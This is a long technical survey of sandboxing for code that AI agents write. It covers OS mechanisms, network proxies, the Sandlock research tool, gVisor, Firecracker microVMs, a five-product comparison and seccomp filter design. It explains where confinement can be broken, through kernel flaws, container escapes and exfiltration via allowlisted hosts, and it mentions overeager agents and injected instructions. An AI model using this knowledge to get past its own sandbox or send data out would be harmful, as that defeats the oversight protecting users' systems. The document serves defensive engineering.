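```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr"))
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/sales"))
```

Each line of a Seatbelt profile names a class of operation and may add a condition such as a path. A user can start any program under a profile with the command sandbox-exec. Apple deprecated this command years ago and has never fully documented the profile language, but the command still works and developers of other tools rely on it. Unlike Landlock's layers, Seatbelt profiles generally don't stack, so a build tool that sandboxes its own steps can fail if it is already running in a sandbox.

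FreeBSD's Capsicum controls access through descriptors instead of global names. A process opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, which it can't leave. After that, it can't open a file by an absolute path or connect to an address of its choice. It can still use the descriptors it holds, within the rights attached to each, and open files beneath a folder whose descriptor it has. This follows least privilege closely, but Python loads its libraries by path, so a launcher can't just switch the mode on and start an ordinary script. Linux recently added a similar mechanism. Root.cz's *Linuxové jádro 7.3 zlepšuje správu VRAM a zrychluje Btrfs* describes a special file system in Linux 7.3 in which normal path operations fail. A process can move into it with a new system call and then reach files only through descriptors it opened beforehand.

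OpenBSD restricts access with two system calls, pledge and unveil. A process uses pledge to limit itself to certain classes of operation, such as "rpath" for reading files or "inet" for internet access, and by default the kernel kills it if it attempts anything else. It uses unveil to list the paths it needs, and the rest of the file system is then hidden from it.

| Mechanism | What the policy names | Who applies it | Usual response to a forbidden request |
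|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Folders, ports, capabilities | The process itself, or a launcher's child before it loads the program | EACCES for files and ports |
| Bubblewrap | Folders that exist inside the sandbox | A launcher | ENOENT for a missing path |
| Seatbelt | Classes of operation, often with paths | The process itself or a launcher | EPERM |
| Capsicum | Descriptors and the rights on each | The process itself | An error code of its own |
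| pledge | Classes of operation | The process itself | Death of the process |
| unveil | Paths | The process itself | ENOENT, or EACCES for the wrong kind of access |

OpenBSD's developers designed pledge and unveil for programs whose authors know what their code does and can add the calls in the right place. A model could add the calls to a script it writes, but then the untrusted code would set its own limits. A launcher can't simply make the calls beforehand, because both restrictions lapse when the process loads a new program unless the launcher has already set promises for that program. Landlock's restrictions persist when a new program loads, so a harness can impose them on a script that contains no Landlock calls.

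### Why network control goes through a proxy

Restricting an agent's connections by port does little, because nearly every website uses port 443. A rule that lets pip reach the package registry also lets it reach almost any other server. A rule based on the registry's IP address would be narrower, but large sites change their addresses often and share them with unrelated sites. The developer would rather allow a host name, but the program has usually translated the name into an IP address before the kernel opens a connection.

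A proxy is a program that makes connections for other programs. The harness starts one outside the sandbox, removes the script's direct access to the network, and sets the usual environment variable that tells programs to use a proxy. Pip then sends the proxy a connection request containing the registry's hostname. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist. If the name is listed, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection, and relays the encrypted traffic. A program that ignores the variable has no network access.

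The sandbox has to make the proxy the only route to the network. Landlock's port rules can't do this, because a rule that allows the proxy's port allows the same port on every other server. An empty network namespace works if the harness also places a local socket inside the sandbox that connects to the proxy. Since version 10, a Landlock policy can get a similar result by blocking TCP and UDP and allowing only that socket's path.

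Even a perfect allowlist of hosts can let data out, because many useful hosts accept data from anyone. If the list includes a site for sharing source code, the script can send the sales table to an attacker's account there, and the proxy records a connection to a permitted host. The proxy has to read the request to distinguish the attacker's account from a legitimate one, but HTTPS encrypts the request.

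The harness can let the proxy decrypt traffic by making programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy controls. The proxy can then allow package downloads and refuse uploads. Decryption also exposes every password in the traffic to the proxy, and some programs reject the certificate. A download can still carry information out of the sandbox, because anyone who can read the server's logs or download counts can see what was downloaded. This channel resembles the bill in Lampson's example and carries much less information than an open connection.

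### Sandlock, which splits the decisions

Landlock is fast and safe from argument races, but it works from fixed rules. A supervisor can base its decisions on the host, the program's arguments or the state of the task, but each decision takes time. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock uses both. It makes each decision at the earliest point where the necessary information is available, and it refuses the operation if the decision can't be made at any point without a race.

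| Decision | When the answer is known | Where Sandlock decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which folders and TCP ports the script may use | Before it starts | Landlock |
| Which system calls it may never make | Before it starts | Seccomp filter |
| Which host a connection may reach | At the call | Supervisor |
| Whether starting a certain program should tighten the policy | At the call | Supervisor, with a function from the harness |
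| Which web requests may leave | At the request | Local proxy |
| Whether to keep the script's file changes | After the run | Harness, from a separate copy |

When the script connects to a server under a host rule, the supervisor copies the address, checks that copy and makes the connection through a duplicate of the script's socket. The supervisor looks up the allowed host names once, at the start, and keeps the answers, so nobody can later point an allowed name at an internal server. This means the policy can't contain wildcards such as "any host of this company".

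This arrangement can handle a single command that installs and then tests. When the script starts the test runner, the supervisor holds the execve call and passes the program's arguments to a function the harness supplied, which can withdraw all network access for the rest of the run. Before reading the arguments, the supervisor freezes every thread and process that could change them, and if it can't, it refuses the call. The protection comes from withdrawing network access. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the program's name to block anything, since hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

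Sandlock can also undo file changes. The supervisor redirects writes to a separate folder and merges that folder with the original whenever the script reads, so the script's reads include its own changes while the real files stay unchanged. Afterwards the harness can apply the changes, discard them or leave them for inspection. If the script deleted "temporary" files that another project needs, the developer could see the deletions before they were applied to the real files. But Sandlock can't take back data the script has already sent over the network.

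To guard against information leaks, Wang and Zheng connect separately confined stages with pipes. One stage could read the sales table without network access and pass only monthly totals to a second stage, which has network access but can't open the table. A compromised first stage could still hide other data in the totals, because Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but doesn't check what goes through the pipe.

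### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a modest machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and an NVMe solid-state disk, running Linux 6.18. In the median of 20 runs, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a command that only prints a word. Running the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as running it in Sandlock. An agent that runs 50 short commands would wait about a quarter of a second in total for Sandlock and more than ten seconds for Docker.

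| Test | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis database, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay under | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |
| Supervised network message and reply, median | 20 µs | 55 µs |
| Supervised network message and reply, 99% stay under | 33 µs | 114 µs |

The Redis differences are within the variation between runs, and Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined rate. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it is of little use for measuring the supervisor's effect. The message test does measure that effect. It runs both ends of the connection in sandboxes, and the median delay nearly triples. The added delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least 100 ms, but a test suite that exchanges 100,000 messages with a local database would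 take about 3.5 seconds longer. Wang and Zheng give no timings for supervised file access, although a build can open thousands of files and the default method of capturing writes involves the supervisor each time a file is opened.

They also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allows and refuses the right things. Four tested reads and writes, which worked inside the permitted folders and failed outside them. A connection to a listed host succeeded and one to an unlisted host failed. One stage of a pipeline could read a private folder and a neighbouring stage couldn't. The last two checks exceeded a four-process limit and a 64 MB memory limit, and Sandlock stopped both. All ten came out as the policy required, which shows that the parts work together in simple cases, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

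Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary and leave a systematic study of compatibility for later, but Python, make, Node and pytest ran unmodified once the policy included their temporary folders. Sandlock refuses to start on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6, so it never falls back silently to weaker file or TCP rules. It sends all UDP traffic through the supervisor because Landlock had no UDP rules when it was designed. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) has since added them, so policies that depend only on UDP ports could move to the faster path.

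Even with faster rules, Sandlock would still depend on the security of the developer's own kernel. The script makes its permitted system calls to that kernel, and a flaw in the code that handles one of them could let the script bypass Landlock, the filter and the supervisor together. For hostile code from many customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead.

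## When should the code get a kernel of its own?

Seccomp, Landlock and the tools built on them protect the host only if its kernel has no exploitable flaw in the code that handles permitted system calls. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise".

Containers have the same weakness, because all the containers on a host call one kernel. A container gives a group of processes its own namespaces, usually with a filter and resource limits, and looks like a separate machine from inside. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary program control memory belonging to the system.

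*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over two years, compared with 11 in five programs that isolate sandboxed code. Code in any one sandbox probably can't reach most of the kernel flaws, because they are in drivers and features the sandbox never uses. But nobody can predict which of next year's flaws will be reachable through system calls such as `read` or `openat`.

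A stricter filter exposes less of the kernel but breaks more programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Since it is impossible to know in advance what code the model will write, the harness has to plan for a number of calls near 224. The alternative is to give the code a different kernel to call.

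### One file read, three ways

Suppose the sales script runs in a container and opens sales.csv. The openat call goes to the host kernel, which looks up the path within the container's view of the files and returns a descriptor. The read call then copies the data from the disk cache that the whole machine shares. The host kernel runs all of this code on arguments the script chose, so one exploitable flaw in it is enough for an escape. A flaw in the container runtime, the program that sets up the container, can also be enough. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list four published flaws in two years for runc, the runtime underneath Docker, and class all four as escapes.

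In gVisor, the same openat call goes to a program called the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux in Go. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to catch the script's calls and divert them. The Sentry requests the file from a companion process, the Gofer, which opens it and returns a descriptor. In the directfs configuration, the Sentry can open files itself. When the script reads the table, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host kernel, with its own arguments, and passes the data on. Some other calls never involve the host. For example, if the script requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own table of processes.

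To escape, an attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, reachable through a system call that the Sentry's filter permits. gVisor's developers argue that the two kernels are unlikely to share a flaw because they share no code, and that Go rules out the memory errors behind many kernel exploits. An attacker who takes over only the Sentry still gets every file and connection the sandbox was using. The filter can also be at fault, as it was in gVisor's only published escape, from 2018.

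Amazon Web Services built Firecracker for its cloud. It runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines that each have their own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. When the script opens sales.csv, the guest kernel finds the file on a virtual disk. If the data isn't yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests certain blocks of that disk. The request leaves the virtual machine through KVM, the part of the host kernel that manages virtual machines, and the Firecracker process reads the blocks from a disk image on the host. The host kernel never handles the file name. Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared folders to limit the guest's access to the host's file system code, which is large and complex.

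Firecracker is designed as if the guest kernel were already hostile, so an attacker who controls that kernel still needs a flaw in KVM or in Firecracker itself to reach the host. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose program that does the same job. KVM adds another 120,000 lines. A launcher called the jailer runs Firecracker inside a second sandbox with its own file tree and seccomp filter, which an attacker who took over Firecracker would also have to escape. Exploiting a flaw in KVM would bypass this sandbox, because KVM is part of the host kernel.

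| Boundary | What handles the script's calls | What still reaches the host kernel | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Every permitted call | The host kernel or the container runtime |
| gVisor | Sentry | Calls that the Sentry and Gofer make | The Sentry, then the host kernel or gVisor's own confinement |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel | KVM operations, and Firecracker's calls for disk and network | KVM, or Firecracker and then its own confinement |

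Firecracker has had failures too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list two flaws from 2026 that crossed the boundary to the host, one in device emulation and one in the jailer, although they found no published demonstration of a full takeover. The device flaw is in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. An early AWS account lists only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard as devices, and in 2020 Agache and colleagues named PCI among the features they had left out to keep Firecracker simple. A later version must have introduced both PCI support and the flaw.

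### Isolation within a process

WebAssembly confines code without giving it its own kernel or even its own process. It is an instruction format for an imaginary processor. A runtime translates a WebAssembly program, called a module, into machine code and restricts it to its own block of memory. The module can't make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime supplies, so a harness could supply one that reads sales.csv and none that opens a socket. The boundary fails if the runtime translates the module incorrectly or a supplied function has a flaw, and the attacker then has the same access as the surrounding process.

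The problem for an agent's everyday work is that all the code has to be compiled to WebAssembly. Developers have done this for the Python interpreter, so a script that only adds up a table can run. But packages with parts written in C need their own WebAssembly versions, and a module normally can't start other programs, which rules out most shell commands and many test suites. Agache and colleagues rejected a similar approach, relying on a language runtime such as Java's, because customers of AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, upload arbitrary Linux programs. They also note that running several customers' code in one process makes it harder to resist attacks such as Spectre, in which a program infers secret data from side effects of the processor's work.

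### Five products with their default settings

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-generated code on one Linux server with default settings. They assumed a single operator who trusts the server but not the code. They excluded side channels and attacks by one customer on another, and didn't attempt any escapes.

Each product ran two small jobs 100 times. The light job printed text, and the heavy one started Python and loaded the data packages pandas and numpy. During these runs, the researchers recorded which system calls the host kernel received from the program between it and the sandbox. They also read 28 pieces of system information inside each sandbox and checked whether each one matched the host's.

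| Product | Engine | Design | Different host calls, light and heavy job | Calls the engine's filter permits | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker | MicroVM | 13, 13 | 55 | 0 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 5, 8 | Filter present, not counted | 1 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | MicroVM | 22, 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gvisor | gVisor | User-space kernel | 33, 41 | 84 | 2 |
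| daytona | runc | Container | 57, 62 | No filter | 10 |

Loading Python barely changes the figures for the microVMs, because the guest kernel handles Python's calls. The filter column matters more against an attacker. Firecracker used 13 different calls, but someone who took it over could try all 55 that its filter permits. Microsandbox also uses microVMs, but someone who took over its engine would face no filter.

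Daytona leaked the most because a container reads much of its system information from the host's kernel. The leaks included the kernel version, the processor model and the disks' serial numbers. Knowing the kernel version helps an attacker choose a flaw that affects it, and a serial number lets code recognise the same server on a later run. The count of ten isn't exact, since one disk result changed between runs. gVisor leaked the host's total memory and the computer's product name, which can identify the cloud provider if the machine is rented. Arrakis leaked only the processor model, and its operator can change the setting that exposes it.

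Another test covered 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. Code could reach 5 of them in gvisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox, 11 in daytona and 12 in arrakis. A feature that code can reach may have no flaw to exploit. The guest kernel provides most of these features in a microVM such as microsandbox, whereas the host kernel provides them in daytona, so the same count of 11 represents very different risks. The study is a preprint based on one host, and these counts in particular are too weak to rank the products.

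### Why the defaults can matter more than the engine

Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter and several other protections. Runc supports all of them, but daytona's code hardcodes privileged mode, so an operator can't restore them without changing the source. The table shows no filter because daytona uses this mode, and a container with Docker's usual settings would have one.

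The products differed even more in how up to date their engines were. The engines' developers generally released fixes on the day they announced a flaw, but some products didn't include them. By May 2026, arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The default version of Firecracker in e2b's self-hosted edition was 399 days old, and the fix for the PCI flaw had been available for at least 44 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't find out which version e2b runs in its own cloud. Daytona, with the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date because a normal Docker installation includes a recent runc. The products may have changed versions since then.

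gVisor's developers often fix a flaw long before they publish it. For its four most recent published flaws, the fixed version came out between 165 and 458 days before the announcement, and anyone who installed new releases regularly already had the fix.

It also matters how thoroughly each engine has been searched for flaws that nobody has published yet. One way to search is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Of the five engines, only gVisor has a fuzzer that runs continuously and publishes its results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its public test system only checks that they compile. One of the 18 covers the virtual disk code in which an outside auditor found a serious flaw by hand in 2026. Runc has two fuzzing programs, which cover only a small part of its code. Firecracker's public code includes no fuzzer, though AWS may well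 run one privately.

Libkrun, the engine in microsandbox, has no published flaws. It also has no public fuzzer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it, so the lack of published flaws could mean only that few people have looked for them.

An operator who chooses a microVM for its strong boundary can therefore end up with an engine that is a year old or has no filter. A well-maintained gVisor installation could be safer, even for someone who considers hardware virtualisation stronger in principle. gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware alone makes a system more secure.

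### What each boundary costs

Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for other tools. They developed a competing tool, Sandlock, which starts in a few milliseconds, so their figures are useful only for orders of magnitude.

| Boundary | Approximate start-up | What it needs | What may not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | Usually user namespaces | Programs that need files outside the policy |
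| Firecracker | 100 ms | A Linux host with KVM | Direct use of GPUs or folders on the host |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Administrator rights to set up its network | Linux features that the Sentry lacks |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | User namespaces | Calls that the default filter blocks |

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM with a minimal guest kernel starts running application code in less than 125 ms and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead. For Lambda's smallest programs, which had 128 MB, 5 MB is an overhead of about 4%. The 5 MB excludes the memory the guest kernel uses inside the virtual machine, where it may also keep a second copy of files that the host has already cached.

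Even a 125 ms start-up time was too slow for Lambda when a user was waiting, so AWS keeps some microVMs running in reserve. It needs enough to cover the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time, which at 8 requests a second is 8 × 0.125 = 1 microVM. An agent can avoid most of the delay by running all of a session's commands in one microVM, but then anything a malicious package changes during installation is still there when the tests run.

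gVisor's main cost comes later, while the code runs. It has to intercept every system call, and it leaves more of the work to the host than a guest kernel does, so programs that make many calls slow down. Wang and Zheng single out build tools. gVisor's documentation gives no general figure for the slowdown or for memory, but it points out that gVisor can take and release memory as the code runs, whereas a virtual machine typically reserves its share in advance.

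Compatibility also depends on the project. gVisor's Sentry returns ENOSYS for calls to io_uring, a newer Linux interface for fast input and output, so a program without a fallback will fail. A microVM can offer every feature of its guest kernel without exposing the host kernel's implementation. But it needs access to KVM, which many rented virtual machines don't provide, and the harness has to copy the project onto a virtual disk and copy the results back. gVisor runs without KVM and can share a folder directly.

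### Choosing between them

A process sandbox is enough when one developer runs an agent's code on their own machine, keeps the kernel up to date, and mainly worries about mistakes, overeager agents and injected instructions to send files away. These threats don't usually involve a kernel exploit. The protection comes from the rules on file and network access, and a microVM that contained the developer's SSH keys and had an open network connection would provide less of it.

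Code that may deliberately attack the kernel should run under gVisor or in a microVM, preferably on a machine that holds nothing valuable. This applies, for example, when a developer examines a suspicious package or a laboratory tests a model's hacking skills. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute in which newer models completed more steps of simulated cyberattacks, so ordinary generated code may eventually need the same isolation.

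A service that runs hostile code from several customers on one machine should give each customer a separate virtual machine. An attacker can sign up as a customer and try repeatedly, and a single escape may expose everyone else's data. AWS never relied on containers to separate customers. Lambda's first design used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other, but ran different customers in different virtual machines. The later design gives every program its own microVM. The evidence for this rule is AWS's reasoning and its experience with hundreds of thousands of customers, and AWS has an interest in its own product. The five-product comparison doesn't test the rule because it excluded attacks between customers. Where KVM isn't available, gVisor with one sandbox per customer is a reasonable second choice.

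Separate virtual machines still share a processor, and one may be able to infer another's data from it. AWS therefore turns off hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at the same time, and avoids sharing files or identical memory pages between microVMs. Each microVM also needs its own limits on network access, because code running on a guest kernel can still send a customer's data to any server it can reach.

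## How much function does each permitted system call buy?

In a container or process sandbox, the host kernel carries out the system calls that the filter permits. Permitting a call therefore exposes the kernel code that handles it, but refusing the call may break a program that needs it. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much software depends on a call, but they have only rough measures of the danger it adds.

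### Why a count of calls measures exposure badly

Some system calls give access to far more kernel code than others. The call getpid returns one number, whereas ioctl sends device-specific commands and takes an argument that selects one of hundreds of operations. *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (Tsai, Jain and colleagues, 2016) counted 635 ioctl operations in Linux 3.19. It found that programs in the Ubuntu distribution used 280 of them and that every installation needed 52. A filter that permits ioctl without checking this argument adds only one call to its allowlist but exposes all 635 operations.

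Near-duplicates also count as separate calls. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) lists groups of equivalent calls, such as open and openat, or sendto, sendmsg and sendmmsg. Removing execve from a filter's permitted calls lowers the count by one, but if execveat is still permitted, a hostile program can still start any other program.

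Past flaws are a somewhat better guide. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) collects 45 kernel flaws, dated 2008 to 2023, that attackers exploit through specific system calls. It derives a filter for each of nine widely used server programs, such as Nginx and PostgreSQL, and checks which flaws each filter would have blocked. The table shows some of the flaws it lists under a single call or its direct variant.

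| Call | Flaws in the sample | Servers, of nine, whose filter blocks them |
|---|---|---|
| execve or execveat (start a program) | 10 | 6 |
| setsockopt (configure a connection) | 4 | 1 |
| ptrace (control another process, as a debugger does) | 2 | 9 |
| keyctl (manage keys stored in the kernel) | 2 | 9 |
| bpf (load small programs into the kernel) | 1 | 9 |
| write | 1 | 0 |

Refusing ptrace, keyctl and bpf would have blocked five flaws without removing any function these servers need. No filter could have blocked the flaw in write without breaking the servers, because they all need that call. The call with the most flaws, execve, is hardly possible to refuse a coding agent, which needs it to start pip and the tests. These numbers are only a rough guide to future danger, because kernel developers have fixed the old flaws and a call with no known flaws may have been examined less.

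### Weighted completeness

Tsai and colleagues wanted to help developers of new operating systems find out how much existing software would run on an unfinished system. Their calculation also works for a sandbox if we treat a refused call as missing.

Weighted completeness is the expected share of the programs on a typical installation that a given set of calls supports. A program counts as supported only if the set contains every call it might make, and if everything the program depends on is supported as well. Popular programs count for more:

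```
                          sum of p over the supported programs
weighted completeness  ≈  ------------------------------------
                          sum of p over all programs

p = installations that include the program / all installations
```

The formula is an approximation because the survey data behind it doesn't record which programs are installed on the same machine. Tsai and colleagues assume that people install each program independently of the others, except where one requires another.

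Suppose only four programs exist:

| Program | Share of installations | Calls it might make |
|---|---|---|
| File viewer | 100% | read, write, openat |
| Downloader | 60% | read, write, openat, socket |
| Test runner | 30% | read, write, openat, execve |
| Debugger | 10% | read, write, openat, execve, ptrace |

The shares add up to 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.0, which is the average number of these programs on a machine. Each set of permitted calls then has a value:

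| Permitted calls | Supported programs | Weighted completeness |
|---|---|---|
| read, write | None | 0% |
| read, write, openat | File viewer | 1.0 / 2.0 = 50% |
| read, write, openat, ptrace | File viewer | 1.0 / 2.0 = 50% |
| read, write, openat, execve | File viewer, test runner | 1.3 / 2.0 = 65% |
| read, write, openat, socket | File viewer, downloader | 1.6 / 2.0 = 80% |
| read, write, openat, socket, execve | All but the debugger | 1.9 / 2.0 = 95% |
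| All six | All | 100% |

The value of a call depends on which other calls the filter permits. If the filter already permits read and write, adding openat gains 50 percentage points, but openat alone would gain nothing. Adding ptrace gains nothing unless the filter also permits execve, and then it gains only 5 points.

For the real calculation, Tsai and colleagues analysed the machine code of all 30,976 packages in Ubuntu 15.04 and took installation shares from a survey of 2.9 million Ubuntu and Debian installations. They ranked the calls by the probability that a randomly chosen installation contains at least one program that needs them, then added them in that order. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of calls added.

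| Calls supported | Weighted completeness | Points gained per added call |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.12% | 0.03 |
| 81 | 10.68% | 0.23 |
| 145 | 50.09% | 0.62 |
| 202 | 90.61% | 0.71 |
| 272 | 100% | 0.13 |

Permitting the first 40 calls adds almost no function because even the simplest programs need about that many. Agache and colleagues counted only 15 for a trivial program, but they presumably counted the calls it makes in one run, whereas Tsai and colleagues count every call it could make. Most of the gain comes from the calls between the 81st and the 202nd. The last 70 calls add only 9.4 points, so they are good candidates for refusal.

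Choosing the right calls matters more than permitting many. Graphene, which runs Linux programs on a compatibility layer, supported 143 calls and scored 0.42%. Adding two missing scheduling calls would have raised its score to 21.1%. FreeBSD's layer for Linux programs supported 225 calls and scored only 62.3%, although the 202 highest-ranked calls would have scored 90.61%.

These percentages describe all the software on many people's machines, so they don't predict whether one developer's tests will run. The data show which programs people have installed, not which ones they use, and predate the calls that Linux has gained since 2015. The calculation is also too pessimistic, because it assumes that a program fails if the kernel lacks even one call it might make.

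### Programs that can do without a call

In *Loupe*, Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues (2023) measured how many system calls programs can do without. Loupe first runs a program on a chosen task, such as its test suite, and records every system call the program makes. It then repeats the task twice for each call, once making the call fail with ENOSYS and once making it report success without doing anything. A test script checks whether the program still works, and Loupe can also check for changes in speed and memory use. A final run withholds all the dispensable calls at once, in case the program can do without any one of them but not all.

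For the database Redis, the number of calls depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Analysing the machine code | 103 |
| Recording the calls during the test suite | 68 |
| Loupe, with the test suite | 42 |
| Loupe, with the standard benchmark | 20 |

Lefeuvre and colleagues studied seven programs closely and found that, on average, 46% of the system calls made during test suites could fail or falsely report success without breaking the tests. The share ranged from 31% to 58% for the web servers Nginx and Lighttpd, respectively. In the simpler benchmarks, the average was 60%. A filter therefore probably supports more software than its weighted completeness suggests.

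The Loupe result is also limited as a guide to sandboxing because it counts refusing a call and faking it together. Lefeuvre and colleagues did this because they wanted to save developers of new operating systems unnecessary work. Faking is riskier in a sandbox. For example, programs use mprotect to change the access permissions on parts of their own memory, and an experimental operating system called HermiTux fakes this call by reporting success without doing anything. A program that tries to make its memory read-only would continue with the memory still writable. A developer testing a prototype can accept that, but a sandbox shouldn't quietly disable a program's own protection. Refusing the call is generally better because the program can at least detect the failure.

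Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the program can handle every refusal. A refused call may matter only when the disk is full or a connection drops, and the tests may cover neither. Loupe refused calls only with ENOSYS, and a program may react differently to another error code.

### Docker's default filter

Docker's default profile isn't tailored to any particular program. Docker describes it as an allowlist and says in its documentation that it disables "around 44 system calls out of 300+". That figure has been there for about ten years, although the kernel has gained calls in that time. In 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 calls that the profile permits unconditionally.

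*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that containers can make more than 250 system calls by default and that Docker blocks about 50. Adding or subtracting these numbers doesn't show what a container can do. Docker's profile covers several processor architectures, so its list includes calls such as chown32, which 64-bit programs on Intel and AMD processors don't have. It also permits some calls, such as mount, only if the container has a particular administrator right.

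Docker calls the profile moderately protective and widely compatible, which seems fair. The profile blocks keyctl, for example, which none of the nine servers in the SysComb study needed. But it permits about six times as many calls as Redis needs to pass its tests. Zhan and colleagues describe a 2017 kernel flaw that attackers inside a container could exploit through socket and setsockopt to gain higher privileges. No general-purpose profile can block those two calls, because network programs depend on them.

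IBM's Nabla containers are much stricter. According to Zhan and colleagues, they permit only seven host system calls, because a library inside the container performs most of the kernel's functions. However, developers have to recompile every application and container image.

### Letting a tool write the filter

A developer who wants a tighter filter than Docker's can derive one automatically from the program's code. Chestnut, a tool built by Canella and colleagues, searches the machine code for the instruction that makes a system call. The call's number is in a processor register at that point, so Chestnut works backwards through the code to find where that number was set. The C library contains code for almost every system call, so Chestnut also maps which functions call which others and permits only the system calls the program can reach. Another version of Chestnut derives the filter from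 source code during compilation.

Canella and colleagues tested Chestnut on 18 programs under Linux 5.0, which had 349 system calls. On average, the compiler version blocked 302 of these calls and the machine-code version blocked 288. They also ran a website for six months on Nginx, using a filter generated by the compiler version. The server handled about 100,000 requests and never made a blocked call.

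Chestnut's filters were still looser than necessary. The compiler version permitted 105 calls for Nginx, which used 48 of them during testing. Other filters were too tight. The machine-code version missed 13 calls that the database SQLite needed, which Canella and colleagues attribute to unfinished parts of their prototype. Git's diff and log commands failed because git started another program, which inherited git's filter and needed calls that the filter blocked.

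Any tool that analyses code before it runs can miss libraries that the program chooses at run time, code that it generates then, and other programs that it starts. Sysfilter works from machine code, but according to Rossi and colleagues it permits too many calls from shared libraries. B-Side can identify phases in a program's machine code and derive a filter for each, but other software has to enforce the filters.

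Recording a running program avoids much of this guesswork, but it misses any call that the program doesn't make during the recording. Rossi and colleagues recorded their nine servers running test suites that covered 79.3% of the code on average. All nine passed the same suites under the resulting filters, but a server may still need other calls in code that its tests didn't cover. Zhan and colleagues argue that cloud services can't accept such gaps. Their tool permits every call that code analysis finds. When the program makes one of the doubtful calls, the tool checks whether the program reached it by a route that the analysis predicted.

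The system calls a program needs also change while it runs. A web server reads its configuration and opens its ports at the start, then mostly answers requests. Several tools therefore derive one filter for start-up and a tighter one for normal service, a method known as temporal specialisation. SysPart derives these filters from machine code. SysComb supports more phases, but the developer has to name the functions that mark the transitions. When the server reaches one of these functions, a small program in the kernel switches to the next filter.

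SysComb has two modes. In the tighten-only mode, the server can't regain a call once it has lost it, so each filter must also permit every call that later phases will need. In the least-privilege mode, each filter permits only the calls that the current phase needs, and the next phase can regain a blocked call. The table shows how many fewer calls each filter permitted, on average, than a single filter for the whole run.

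| Phase | Tighten-only mode | Least-privilege mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Answering requests | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

Least privilege helps most while the server is starting up or waiting, but the two modes hardly differ while it answers requests, which is when outsiders can most easily attack it. For that phase, Rossi and colleagues report better protection against 17 of their 45 kernel flaws than a single filter gives.

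Because SysComb can restore access to system calls, an attacker might make the server jump to a phase with a more permissive filter. To reduce this risk, it accepts only transitions that occurred during recording. SysComb needs administrator rights to load its filters, whereas an ordinary user can install a seccomp filter.

SysComb's checks also take longer than seccomp's. In a test, a getpid call took 166 ns without a filter, 217 ns with seccomp, 303 ns with SysComb set only to log forbidden calls, and 487 ns with SysComb set to block them. The relative difference between SysComb and seccomp was much smaller for the complete servers.

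### When nobody has seen the program

These tools all need a program to analyse or record, but a model-written script doesn't exist when somebody writes the policy. The policy writer can know in advance only the script's language, such as Python, and perhaps which other tools are installed.

Analysing the Python interpreter doesn't narrow the policy much. Tsai and colleagues assume that a script needs no system calls beyond those that the interpreter and its main libraries need, which is a reasonable upper limit for ordinary scripts. But Python's ctypes module lets a script call C library functions directly, and a package installed with pip may include machine code that nobody has analysed. SysComb also doesn't work directly with Python, because it looks for transitions in the interpreter's machine code, where every script uses many of the same functions.

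A per-language allowlist can still work well for a judge, a program that runs submitted solutions against test cases. Solutions to self-contained problems, such as those in HumanEval, need only the language runtime and its standard libraries. The judge can use one list for Python and another for compiled C++ programs. It can also compile the C++ code separately, so the compiled program doesn't inherit the compiler's permission to start other programs.

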